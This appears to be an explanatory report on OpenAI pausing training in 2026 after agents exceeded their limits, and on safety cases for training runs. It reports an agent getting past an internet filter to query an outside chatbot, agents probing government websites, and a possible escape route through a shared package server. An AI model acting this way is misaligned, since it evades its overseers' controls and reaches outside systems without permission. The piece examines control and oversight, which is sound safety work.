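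On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning (training through rewards) that prepared its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet connection and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Associated Press instead linked the September pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

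Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

A pause is a crude form of prevention because it stops harmless work along with dangerous work. OpenAI accepted this because it could not rely on reviewing each action afterwards. Its agents could act outside the company within minutes, and nobody could take back a question once an outside chatbot had received it. But detection was important to the decision, because OpenAI paused only after finding out what its agents had done. Its records showed where the existing barriers had failed, and the pause gave staff time to build better ones. The September incident suggests that the first improvements were not enough, although nobody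 can know what would have happened without them.

OpenAI has also called for safety cases before training runs continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Industries where accidents can kill people have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as part of development. Extending safety cases to training makes sense for AI agents, because they can use tools and reach outside systems while they are still learning.

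In a safety case for a training run with tools, the developer might claim that the agents can't reach the internet. It would have to support this with the network's design, the results of attempts to break out, and the records of earlier runs. A reviewer who knew about the July attack would ask whether agents could send messages through a shared package server. A safety case therefore needs good audit trails, because the developer has to know how its last agents escaped to show convincingly that the next ones won't.

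A safety case also has the weakness of any human approval. The developer writes the argument and usually wants the run to continue, and a busy reviewer may accept a long document without testing its main claims. A safety case works as a gate only if a competent person independent of the developer can reject it and the run then stays stopped.
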